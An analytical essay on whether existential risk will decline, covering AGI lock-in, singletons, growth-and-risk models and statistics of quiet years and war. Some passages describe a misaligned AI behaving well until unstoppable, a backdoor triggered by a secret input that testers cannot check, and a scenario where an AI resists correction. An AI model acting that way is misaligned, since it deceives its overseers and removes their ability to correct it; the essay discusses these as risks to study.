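*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) suggests that an institution with no serious rivals would not need to align a superintelligence, because human-level AI would be enough to keep it in power. The institution could stop improving its AI, or have many copies of a trusted system check each slightly stronger one. It could use slow and expensive safety methods because it would not have to compete with anyone who skipped them.

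This reply depends on the institution being dominant. If several companies or states are developing the technology, a later one may fail even if the first succeeds. Bostrom makes the same point about hidden accidents, where one actor's caution helps only if incautious actors don't rush in afterward. In *What is a Singleton?* he suggests that an agency with a decisive technological lead could prevent others from catching up, but he also warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be dangerous if its opponents have significant power. The decisive event would then be one actor or coalition gaining control over everyone else's development, and the struggle for that control could itself cause a catastrophe.

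### Threats that survive alignment

An aligned AI does what its operators intend, which may include attacking others. If several rival states have aligned AI, the risk of war may be as high as before, or higher. Bostrom notes that states' stronger domestic control may have made past wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

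Carl Shulman is more hopeful, expecting aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI "and many other things". In a comment quoted in the EA Forum entry on the time of perils, he writes that the same AI police systems could enforce treaties banning war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Finnveden and colleagues describe how states that do not trust each other might reach such a treaty. The states could jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise between their interests, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it.

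A system like this would address dangerous incentives directly, but states would first have to agree to give up control. The Cold War is discouraging evidence. Bostrom observes that decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, even though both sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat.

In a hidden accident, as Bostrom defines it, even fully coordinated leaders would go ahead with a dangerous technology because they would wrongly believe that its benefits outweighed its harms. A singleton that kept inventing things would therefore still face this risk. It could avoid the risk by ending all invention, but Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

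Some people doubt that the problem the singleton is supposed to solve is real. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable and stresses the downsides of relying too much on governance.

### Dangers that build up

Protecting against a single cause helps less if many causes combine to produce a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could end humanity's prospects. The decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

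Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into networks through household devices, and surveillance has spread through both democracies and dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

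In the decisive catastrophe, a misaligned superintelligence is a single source of disruption that can reach almost every system society depends on, and aligning it would remove the cause. The accumulative catastrophe has no single cause to remove, because many AI systems each affect part of society and their effects amplify one another. Some of these systems are doing exactly what someone wants, such as spying on citizens or spreading propaganda. Stopping the cyberattack would help for a while, but society would still be fragile, and another shock could bring it down.

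One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the rapid global effects of COVID-19. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why survivors could never rebuild. The scenario is therefore more convincing as a path to global catastrophe than to existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis that concerns only catastrophic risk.

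A singleton might still control accumulating harms, which resemble the many small harms in Bostrom's table, but only through continuing regulation. In Bostrom's example of severe global warming, emissions take time to reach dangerous levels, and governments can hold polluters accountable afterwards. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, to prevent a decisive catastrophe, along with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. The network would have to keep working for as long as harms could accumulate.

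### What a 90 percent success leaves behind

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2 per century, of which 0.18 comes from misaligned AI and 0.02 from everything else. A success that permanently removes the AI part cuts the hazard by 90 percent. The table shows the probability of catastrophe in the years that follow if the remaining hazard stays constant, halves every century or doubles every century.

| Years after the success | Constant | Halving every century | Doubling every century |
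|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 500 | 9.5% | 2.8% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 2.8% | almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 2.8% | almost 100% |

If an event removes 90 percent of the hazard and the rest stays constant, the next 1,000 years carry as much risk as a single century did before the event. In general, removing a fraction f of a hazard rate h₀ leaves a cumulative hazard of (1 − f)h₀T after T years. If the event removed 99 percent instead of 90, the same risk would take ten times as long to accumulate, but catastrophe would still be certain eventually.

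If the remaining hazard halves every century, the total risk over all time is only 2.8 percent. If it doubles every century instead, it returns to its old level after about 330 years. The doubling case could describe a world in which small harms accumulate faster than anyone repairs them.

### Could the protection last?

An institution that kept suppressing every threat could prevent this long tail of risk. Past institutions have not lasted nearly long enough. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues list foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technology and rebellion among the usual reasons regimes fall or change. They argue that AGI could remove these causes. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI officials would not age, and an AI army that shared the government's goals would have no reason to revolt.

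Under the proposal, the institution would first store its goals digitally, perhaps as whole artificial minds that can judge new situations. Copies and error correction would protect the stored information. For example, if each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 percent. The institution would also spread copies around the world so that no local disaster could destroy them all.

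AI systems then carry out the goals. They have to keep learning, which might change their values, so the institution regularly resets them to an earlier state and has less-changed systems supervise the rest. It also needs enough military and economic power to stop anyone from building a rival institution or weapons of mass destruction. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and technological progress if necessary. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens.

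These claims are about feasibility, and the paper says little about how likely anyone is to do it. The calculation with copies also assumes that errors are independent. If every copy has the same flaw in its values, a majority vote preserves the flaw. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. Holden Karnofsky had earlier named lock-in, the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, as a weak point in his argument that this century may be the most important. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*. *AGI and Lock-in* fills in much of the detail, but nobody has tested an institution of this kind.

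If such an institution did last, it could be the catastrophe. *What is lock-in?* gives Riedel's definition, under which an AGI singleton with stable values locks in those values, whatever they are. Bostrom's paper on singletons explains why a bad singleton is worse than an ordinary bad government. When one state stagnates or becomes oppressive, its people can leave, other states can overtake it, and better societies can inspire reform. A bad singleton has no other states or societies to correct it. If it were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe, and the danger would have ended only because that catastrophe had happened.

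Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it settles into a stable state. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, society will eventually enter one. But this does not show that the state will be good. They suggest an institution that resists every source of change except approved ones, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. People could then correct mistakes, but they could also vote to weaken the protection, so some hazard would remain.

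### Could anyone recognise success?

A misaligned AI might behave well until nobody could stop it. Testers could simulate important situations, but not every possible input. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of an AI that behaves badly only when it sees the factors of a particular very large number, which testers cannot calculate. Supervising an AI more closely whenever it receives an unprecedented input might catch this, as might tools that reveal its internal reasoning. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution willing to pay for transparency could probably develop highly transparent AGI, but this would come too late for whoever has to judge the first system.

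Surviving a dangerous step also does not show that the step ended the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which makes the ladder explode and kills everyone. Nobody knows where the top is, so climbers who reach a rung safely learn only that it was not the top one.

Lasting protection is even harder to recognise. Finnveden and colleagues call an institution very stable if an imaginary observer who has seen millions of civilisations like ours would give it a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. Real governments would have to estimate that probability from their own history alone.

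The danger may not end at a specific moment. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected life to a few hundred years, and so on. Although the institution would be founded on a particular date, its chance of collapse would fall gradually over the following centuries.

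## Is there reason to expect a gradual decline?

Risk could also fall without a decisive event if protection improves faster than danger grows. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who defend a version of it, concede that most writers have asserted it without defending it strongly.

### The proposed mechanisms

In a comment quoted in the EA Forum entry on the time of perils, Carl Shulman lists developments that could reduce the risk to almost nothing. The first four rows of the table come from his list, and the last three come from other writers.

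| Mechanism | How it would lower the hazard | Gradual or sudden? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap detection of pathogens | People find and contain outbreaks early | Gradual, with a jump once most outbreaks die out |
| Robust local production | Survivors can make what they need without distant suppliers | Gradual |
| Space settlement | A disaster on one world leaves people alive on others | A jump when the first settlement can support itself, then gradual |
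| Stable policies | Lasting institutions keep dangerous weapons banned | Sudden if one institution imposes the ban, gradual if treaties accumulate |
| Growing wisdom | People learn to handle the power they have | Gradual |
| Growing wealth | Richer societies give up more consumption for safety | Gradual |
| Safety research | New knowledge makes later technologies less dangerous | Gradual |

An epidemic grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. If detection cuts that number from 2 to 1.1, the epidemic slows, but a further cut to 0.9 ends it. Steady investment in detection could therefore produce a fairly sudden drop in risk, though only in the risk from pathogens. Local production covers more dangers because it helps survivors rebuild after a disaster instead of preventing one. This would turn some existential catastrophes into global ones.

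Thorstad objects to several of these arguments. According to *Summary*, an outline of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, he accepts that settling other planets would reduce some risks but doubts that it would help with the most worrying ones, such as misaligned AI. For example, suppose each settlement has an independent 10 percent chance of destruction per century, and there is also a 1 percent chance of a disaster that reaches all of them. Going from three settlements to ten lowers the chance of losing everyone only from about 1.1 percent to about 1 percent, because extra settlements do not reduce the shared risk. Distance might protect a settlement from a pathogen on Earth, but probably not from a hostile AI that can build spacecraft.

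On stable policies, Thorstad grants that international institutions founded today might last several centuries. He finds it less plausible that they or their successors will still be reducing risk in millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI might make institutions last that long, but the decline would then depend on the kind of decisive change that a gradual account was meant to avoid.

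The argument from wisdom goes back to Sagan and Ord, who think humanity is in danger because its power has outgrown its wisdom. According to the *Summary*, Thorstad considers two ways to make this precise and finds neither convincing. Wisdom has to catch up with power, which is also growing, and nobody has measured either.

Only the argument from wealth has a fully worked-out mathematical model. Thorstad considers it the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, though he rejects it too.

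### Why speed can reduce risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a model without safety policy. The hazard rate, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level brings some dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and some protections, such as vaccines. The hazard rate may rise or fall from one level to the next, but it is always above zero.

If technology always advances, it passes through each level exactly once, so one can add up the cumulative hazard H level by level instead of year by year. Write Ȧ for the pace of progress, the amount by which A rises per year. A small step dA takes dA/Ȧ years, and the hazard during that step is δ(A) × dA/Ȧ. Adding up all the steps gives

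H = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

The pace is in the denominator, so doubling it halves the hazard that humanity endures at each level.

Suppose humanity has to pass through three levels of technology with hazards of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.001 a year, after which the danger is negligible. If each level lasts 40 years, the total hazard H is 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent. If progress is twice as fast, H is 0.1 and the chance is 9.5 percent. But during the first 40 years, the faster path is more dangerous, with a 7.7 percent chance of catastrophe compared with 3.9 percent, because humanity reaches the most dangerous level sooner. People living through those decades could reasonably conclude that faster progress had made the world less safe, even though it had halved the total hazard.

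A permanent acceleration in technological growth can make long-run survival possible, as well as reduce total risk. If the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology, A, and A grows linearly, the hazard falls as 1/(1 + t) and humanity has no chance of surviving forever. If A grows with the square of time instead, the hazard falls as 1/(1 + t)², and humanity has some chance of surviving forever.

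However, this result is no reason to expect the hazard to fall. If advanced technology stays dangerous, the cumulative hazard is infinite no matter how fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technological progress has made the world more dangerous so far, following the simple model would mean accelerating it in the "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

### Why a richer society might buy more safety

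Their second model supplies a reason. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a planner who can give up consumption to reduce risk. The technology level A is now the most that society could consume, and the planner chooses the share x that it does consume, so consumption is C = Ax. A value of x below 1 might represent a ban on a risky production process or money spent on pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

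δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. The exponents carry three assumptions:

- α is above zero, so technology makes the world more dangerous if the planner does not respond.
- β is above 1, so each further cut in consumption buys less safety than the one before.
- β is greater than α, so society can become safer without becoming poorer.

In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it allows, the hazard doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level, x falls by half, and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. Growth therefore lets people halve the hazard without reducing their consumption.

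Whether the planner takes this opportunity depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. In the model, one more unit is worth C^(−γ), where C is consumption, so with γ = 1.5, doubling consumption makes a further unit worth about 65 percent less. The planner also discounts the future, and v is the discounted value of civilisation's future, given survival so far.

Now consider raising x by 1 percent. Consumption rises by 1 percent, which is worth C × C^(−γ) = C^(1−γ) for each unit of proportional change. The hazard rises by β percent, which costs βδv on the same scale. At the best choice the two are equal, so

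δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv).

While society is poor, the benefit of consumption outweighs the risk it creates even at x = 1, so the planner makes no sacrifices and the hazard grows along with technology. Once society is rich enough, sacrifices become worthwhile. If γ is above 1, the numerator then falls as consumption grows, while v approaches an upper limit, so the hazard falls towards zero. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and Nancy Stokey found a similar pattern in a 1998 model of pollution.

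The simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the hazard rate in 2024 is about 0.1 percent a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard peaks around 2049, and the chance of surviving forever from 2024 onward is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology in 2024 would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner picked some parameters to match estimates in economics and others to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak is not a forecast.

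The decline after the peak is very slow. With γ = 1.5, consumption has to quadruple for the hazard to halve. Consumption eventually grows at only 0.8 percent a year, because society puts a growing share of its potential output into safety. Each halving therefore takes about 170 years, so no single generation would see much change. A thousand years after the peak, the risk would still be roughly 0.2 or 0.3 percent a century.

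### What the planner has to get right

Whether the hazard declines fast enough to avoid certain catastrophe depends on γ. If γ is 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, so catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is below 1, extra consumption keeps enough of its value that the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. In that case, faster growth can shorten civilisation's expected life, because a society that stagnated at a primitive level might have faced a much smaller hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies as evidence that γ is above 1, but those studies concern ordinary economic behaviour rather than the survival of humanity.

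Growth also has to continue. If technology grew only as a power of time, t^k, k would have to be above 5, using the simulation's values, for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever.

If γ is above 1, any positive discount rate gives the same long-run decline, so the planner does not need to care much about distant generations. Expecting faster growth can even reduce the hazard immediately, because a more valuable future makes sacrifices today more worthwhile. But these results assume a planner who understands the hazard and acts for everyone, and no such planner exists.

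Suppose governments act on only a twentieth of the value of survival, perhaps because each counts only its own citizens. A rough calculation with the simulation's values suggests that the hazard would keep rising for about a century longer and peak at around 1.5 percent a year, about nine times the original peak. The chance of surviving for ever would drop from 65 percent to a few percent. Risk would still follow a Kuznets curve, but most civilisations would die out before they benefited much from the decline.

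Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2024 that existing policy is far from optimal even by conventional cost-benefit standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this work and accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefits of faster growth, but they think policy would have to be severely bad for a long time.

### When dangerous technologies advance alone

Acceleration lowers the cumulative hazard in the simple model because it speeds up dangers and protections equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration does not lower it. The hazard is the product of technology, which grows as (1 + t)^k, and a safety factor, which falls as (1 + t)^(−2) however fast technology grows. The hazard therefore falls as (1 + t)^(k−2), and the cumulative hazard is finite only if k is below 1.

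For example, suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 per century, with t in centuries. If k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is 0.2, and the chance of surviving forever is 82 percent. If the dangerous technology speeds up so that k is 1.5, the hazard still falls forever, but the chance of surviving forever is zero.

AI research might be lopsided if companies speed up AI capabilities much more than the means of controlling them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later AI model. The hazard declines because of this research rather than wealth, and extra time helps only if researchers use it to improve protection. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers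 the hazard.

### When progress itself is dangerous

The argument for speed also weakens if the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than from having them. To model this transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, where ζ measures how strongly the danger responds to the pace of progress. Without policy, the outcome depends on ζ:

- If ζ is below 1, doubling the pace less than doubles the yearly hazard, so acceleration lowers the total.
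- If ζ is 1, the higher yearly hazard and the shorter time cancel out.
- If ζ is above 1, acceleration raises the total, perhaps because people have less time to learn from each experiment before starting the next.

A planner can change this result. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, which justifies more spending on safety. Some safety measures also protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for pathogens, for example, reduces the risk from two biological experiments as easily as from one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration can then lower total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1, if society is already making sacrifices for safety. They warn that their formula exaggerates this advantage, because two laboratories running at the same time need two sets of safety equipment.

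A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which presented the first version of the model, objected that stopping growth would be safer. If growth halted for 1,000 years, the hazard in the model would stay the same, but the commenter expected it to drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. So large a drop is unlikely, because existing nuclear arsenals would remain. How far the hazard would fall depends on how much of today's risk comes from current research and how much from weapons and other dangers that already exist.

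### How the conclusion has changed

In the first version, a 2019 draft that Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote alone, the hazard rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety. Society can assign both workers and scientists to either consumption or safety. The outcome depends mostly on the scale effect, which is the change in risk when consumption and safety grow in the same proportion. If the scale effect is negative, risk falls even if society never increases the share of its resources that goes to safety. If it is moderately positive, risk can rise and then fall as richer people choose to spend more on safety. If it is large and research quickly becomes less productive, nothing can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

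The 2020 version kept the Kuznets curve and argued that faster growth would at first increase risk but improve the chances of long-run survival. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) drew a more cautious lesson from the same model and an earlier one by Charles Jones, suggesting that safety deserves more attention than faster growth, other things being equal. The two lessons are compatible, since a policy can favour safety technology without slowing everything else.

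In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued that acceleration typically lowers the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs. In the December 2024 version of their paper, which contains the model above, they wrote that acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration is itself a source of danger.

In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner replace this broad case for acceleration with the claim that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below this rate, faster growth both increases consumption and reduces risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter post, quotes a passage that explains why the lowest-risk rate may be finite. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, faster growth adds to transition risk while it reduces state risk.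 The lowest-risk rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

2PM concludes that slowing technological progress usually makes civilisation's failure more likely. This does not follow, because the safest pace can be above zero but slower than today's. Suppose state risk is 0.001 a year whatever the pace, and transition risk is 0.004 a year at today's pace and grows with the square of the pace. Progress that takes a year today then carries a total hazard of 0.005. At half the pace it takes two years, and the hazard is 2 × (0.001 + 0.001) = 0.004. At a quarter of the pace it takes four years, and the hazard is back to 0.005. The safest policy is therefore to halve the pace, even though stopping for ever would make catastrophe certain. If the two yearly figures were swapped, the safest policy would be to double the pace.

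### Does consumption cause the danger?

Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's original model, in which consumption drives existential risk, so people become safer by consuming less and spending the difference on protection. The *Summary* reports his reply that technological growth is a more plausible driver of the most worrying risks. If so, the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall. For example, a society could halve its consumption and still have laboratories that can make a dangerous pathogen.

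Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model escapes this criticism. It does in one respect, because technology now raises the hazard directly, through the exponent α, and the risk can still rise and then fall.

The decline still depends on β being greater than α, meaning that giving up consumption reduces risk faster than technology increases it. That assumption may be reasonable for dangers that respond to money and regulation, such as weak defences against pandemics. It is less obvious for a technology that has to fail only once to cause a catastrophe, or that a few people could build in secret. If β is not greater than α, the hazard can fall towards zero only if consumption does too, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner count as another way of destroying civilisation. Thorstad's objection therefore still applies, but only as a doubt about whether β is large enough for the risks that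 matter most.

The simulated decline is also too slow to support the argument people want to make from the model, that action today is enormously valuable. Thorstad's formula gives that result only if the dangerous period is short and later risk is very low, and in the simulation risk takes many centuries to become very low. Faster growth would shorten that time, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result does not require a technology growth rate of 2 percent. Someone who expects AI to raise growth tenfold could expect a much quicker decline, provided the same AI did not add dangers of its own.

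### If the risk never falls

The simplest alternative to a gradual decline is constant risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that under a constant hazard m, humanity's expected lifespan is 1/m, or 1,000 years at 0.1 percent a year. For the risk to stay exactly constant as the economy grows, new protections would have to offset new dangers exactly. Aschenbrenner calls this a "knife-edge assumption" and finds it implicit in earlier economic work that assumes a fixed set of possible catastrophes. A roughly constant risk is easier to believe, since governments may relax when danger falls and respond when it rises.

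Risk might also come in bursts. A new weapon or technology could bring a dangerous decade, followed by a calm period in which people learn to live with it. Long-run survival then depends on whether the bursts end or weaken quickly enough. As with Sittler's 500 risky technologies, a long series of equally dangerous bursts would leave humanity almost no chance. If instead the first burst had a cumulative hazard of 0.1 and each later burst had half the hazard of the one before, the total would be 0.2, and the chance of surviving them all would be 82 percent. The bursts would also end if there were no more dangerous technologies to discover, but nobody knows how close that point is.

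A third possibility is that economic growth increases the danger. Growiec and Prettner describe several scenarios in which a highly capable AI takes control of the economy. In one, the AI starts with goals that suit humanity but fails to recognise or correct the side effects of the rapid growth it causes. These might include severe climate change, pollutants whose dangers are discovered only later, or psychological harm to people who have lost meaningful control over their lives. The AI resists correction, so the side effects accumulate. The hazard rises with consumption towards a limit and never returns to zero, so extinction is eventually certain.

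The scenario is nearly the reverse of the Kuznets curve. Both involve a rich society and a single decision-maker, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner sees the hazard and pays to reduce it, while Growiec and Prettner's AI misjudges it. Wealth reduces risk only if whoever controls the wealth recognizes the danger. Human governments could also overlook slow side effects, so the scenario does not require an AI to be in charge, but it does assume that nobody ever corrects the mistake.

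### What history can settle

Humanity has existed for around 300,000 years, so the risk has almost certainly not always been as high as Ord thinks it is now. If it is that high today, it must have risen, and the question is whether it will fall again.

One reply to Thorstad is that anyone who accepts that risk has jumped from a very low level to a high one has already accepted the surprising part of the time of perils hypothesis. On this view, a later fall is no stranger than risk staying high until humanity dies out. Thorstad has two good answers. First, if large changes in risk are rare, the present level is more likely to persist than to change again soon. Second, he only needs to doubt a quick fall to a very low level, which is one of many ways risk could fall. Neither side can show much by counting possibilities, because the answer depends on what future technologies will do.

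The record since 1949 provides little evidence for favoring one model over another. The table is illustrative, and every curve in it has a hazard rate of about 0.1 percent a year in 2024. In the last row, dangerous crises occur at random, once every 25 years on average, and each has a 2.5 percent chance of ending humanity.

| Model | Chance of surviving 1949–2024 | Chance of surviving the next 1,000 years |
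|---|---|---|
| Rise and fall, as in the simulation | 96% | about 65% |
| Constant | 93% | 37% |
| Mounting towards 0.2% a year | 96% | 15% |
| Bursts | 93% | 37% |

Survival so far was very likely under all four models. It favours the first over the second by a factor of only about 1.03, and it does not favour the first over the third. Yet the models' predictions for the next thousand years differ greatly.

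History is more useful for checking the mechanisms. If wealth buys safety, richer societies should give up more for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that 300 years ago hardly anyone had the idea that humanity could destroy itself, so nobody spent anything to prevent it. By 2020, according to Ord, people were spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. That is roughly a millionth of world economic output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the relevant total is much larger, because it should include the consumption people lose to safety regulation, as well as spending on efforts that also prevent smaller disasters, such as ordinary disease control.

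The direction of this change fits their model, but it is only weak evidence of whether the sacrifices are growing faster than the danger. The comparison with pollution is limited because people can see and breathe dirty air, complain about it and vote for cleaner air. They have no such experience of existential catastrophe to learn from. The model assumes that governments will pay for protection against something that has never happened.

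## What do years without a catastrophe show?

No existential catastrophe has ever happened, and no two states have fought each other with nuclear weapons. This record is the only direct evidence of how often such disasters happen. It rules out very high hazard rates, but 80 years is a short time in which to observe a rare event. The record is also a poor guide to whether the hazard has changed.

### The rule of three

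Suppose the hazard rate has been a constant h for T years. The chance of no catastrophe in that time is e^(−hT). The higher h is, the more surprising a quiet record becomes, and statisticians usually reject a value of h that gives the record a chance below 5 percent. Setting

e^(−hT) = 0.05

gives hT = ln 20, which is 2.996. The upper bound on the hazard rate is therefore about 3/T, a result known as the rule of three.

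Eighty years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 3/80, or almost 4 percent, on the annual risk. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

| True hazard rate per year | Chance of 80 quiet years | Quiet years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 3,000 |
| 0.18%, the average Ord's estimate implies | 87% | 1,700 |
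| 1% | 45% | 300 |
| 3.75% | 5% | 80 |
| 10% | 0.03% | 30 |

If the annual hazard rate were above the bound of 3.75 percent, the chance of getting through the 80 years without a catastrophe would be less than 5 percent. This does not imply a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound.

The hazard may not have been constant. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall point out in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) that when the hazard varies, the same method limits its average over the period. So 80 quiet years suggest only that the cumulative hazard H was below 3. If the hazard rate was 0.5 percent a year for 70 years and 20 percent a year for the last ten, H is 2.35 and the chance of a quiet record is 9.5 percent. That chance is low, but H is still below 3, so the quiet record cannot rule out a very high hazard today.

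### Updating on quiet years

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about h before looking at the record. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

h^(a−1) e^(−bh).

Its average is a/b. The prior carries roughly as much weight as having seen a catastrophes in b years. To update on T quiet years, multiply the density by the chance of such a record, e^(−hT). The result is proportional to

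h^(a−1) e^(−(b+T)h),

which is another gamma distribution with b + T in place of b. The expected hazard rate is now a/(b + T).

The priors in this illustration all have an expected rate of 1 percent a year and differ only in how tightly they are concentrated around it.

| Prior | After 80 quiet years | After 300 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Loose: a = 0.5, b = 50 | 0.38% | 0.14% |
| Medium: a = 1, b = 100 | 0.56% | 0.25% |
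| Firm: a = 10, b = 1,000 | 0.93% | 0.77% |

After 80 years, the loosest and firmest priors give estimates that differ by a factor of 2.4, although they started with the same average and were updated on the same record.

The calculation assumes that h never changes, so all the estimates fall only because people are learning about a fixed rate. If the true rate is always 1 percent, survivors who began with the medium prior will still lower their estimate to 0.56 percent after 80 years and to 0.25 percent after 300, even though the danger in year 301 is the same as in year one. Sandberg points out in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* that a species under constant hazard has the same expected future lifetime however long it has already survived.

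With ordinary disasters, the estimate can also rise, because one catastrophe would raise it to (a + 1)/(b + T). After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be left to revise the estimate. People who track existential risk this way can therefore only see the estimate fall, so its fall is not evidence that the risk is falling.

The chance of a quiet record depends only on H, the total hazard over the period, so a model that lets the hazard change does not solve the problem. Over 80 years, a constant hazard of 0.5 percent a year, one that falls steadily from 1 percent to zero, and one that rises steadily from zero to 1 percent all give H = 0.4 and a 67 percent chance of a quiet record. A quiet record is therefore no evidence for any of the three over the others, and anyone who prefers the falling curve needs other reasons.

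### How long would it take to notice a lower risk?

Suppose a treaty may have cut the hazard rate from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent. After T quiet years, the record favours the lower rate by a factor of

e^(−0.001T)/e^(−0.01T) = e^(0.009T).

The factor reaches 20 to 1 when T is ln 20/0.009, or about 333 years. After 80 years, it is only about 2. Someone who began with even odds would then give the lower rate a probability of 67 percent.

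| Rates compared | Factor after 80 quiet years | Quiet years to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or zero | 2.2 | 300 |
| 1% or 0.1% | 2.1 | 333 |
| 1% or 0.5% | 1.5 | 599 |
| 0.1% or 0.01% | 1.07 | 3,329 |

Smaller improvements take longer to detect, as do improvements that start from a lower hazard. The first two rows also show that 300 years without a catastrophe would support an annual hazard of 0.1 percent almost as strongly as a complete end to the danger, even though a constant hazard at that level makes catastrophe eventually certain.

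Waiting for the evidence is dangerous too. If the treaty had failed and the rate were still 1 percent, the chance of a catastrophe during the 333 years would be 96 percent. Even if the treaty had worked, the chance would be 28 percent.

For disasters that leave survivors, one catastrophe provides far more evidence than one quiet year. It would favour the 1 percent rate by 10 to 1, enough to cancel the evidence from 256 quiet years.

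### Has large-scale war become rarer?

Wars happen often enough to provide a much fuller record. Scholars call the period since the Second World War the "long peace" because it has had few large wars between states. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tests whether this calm reflects a real change or good luck.

Clauset used the Correlates of War dataset, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He started from a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, who studied the statistics of war in the 1940s. In this model, wars begin at random at a constant rate, and their sizes follow a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but not negligibly rare. Clauset's fit, which holds only above about 7,000 deaths, implies that raising the minimum death toll tenfold leaves about three-tenths as many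 wars. Such a process can produce decades of calm by chance and then an enormous war.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), a later chapter that restates the study, defines a large war as one in the top quarter by battle deaths, which means at least 26,625.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939, part of the first period | 10 | 2.7 years |
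| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset simulated many histories to see what chance alone could produce. He kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from those of the 95 real wars. About 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a calm at least as long and as peaceful as the one from 1940 to 2003, and 11 percent contained a burst as violent as 1914–1939. He then extended the simulation beyond 2003, assuming that large wars would continue at their slower post-war pace. In the 2018 study, this pace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change. Even if no large war ever happened again, the change would become significant only a few decades sooner.

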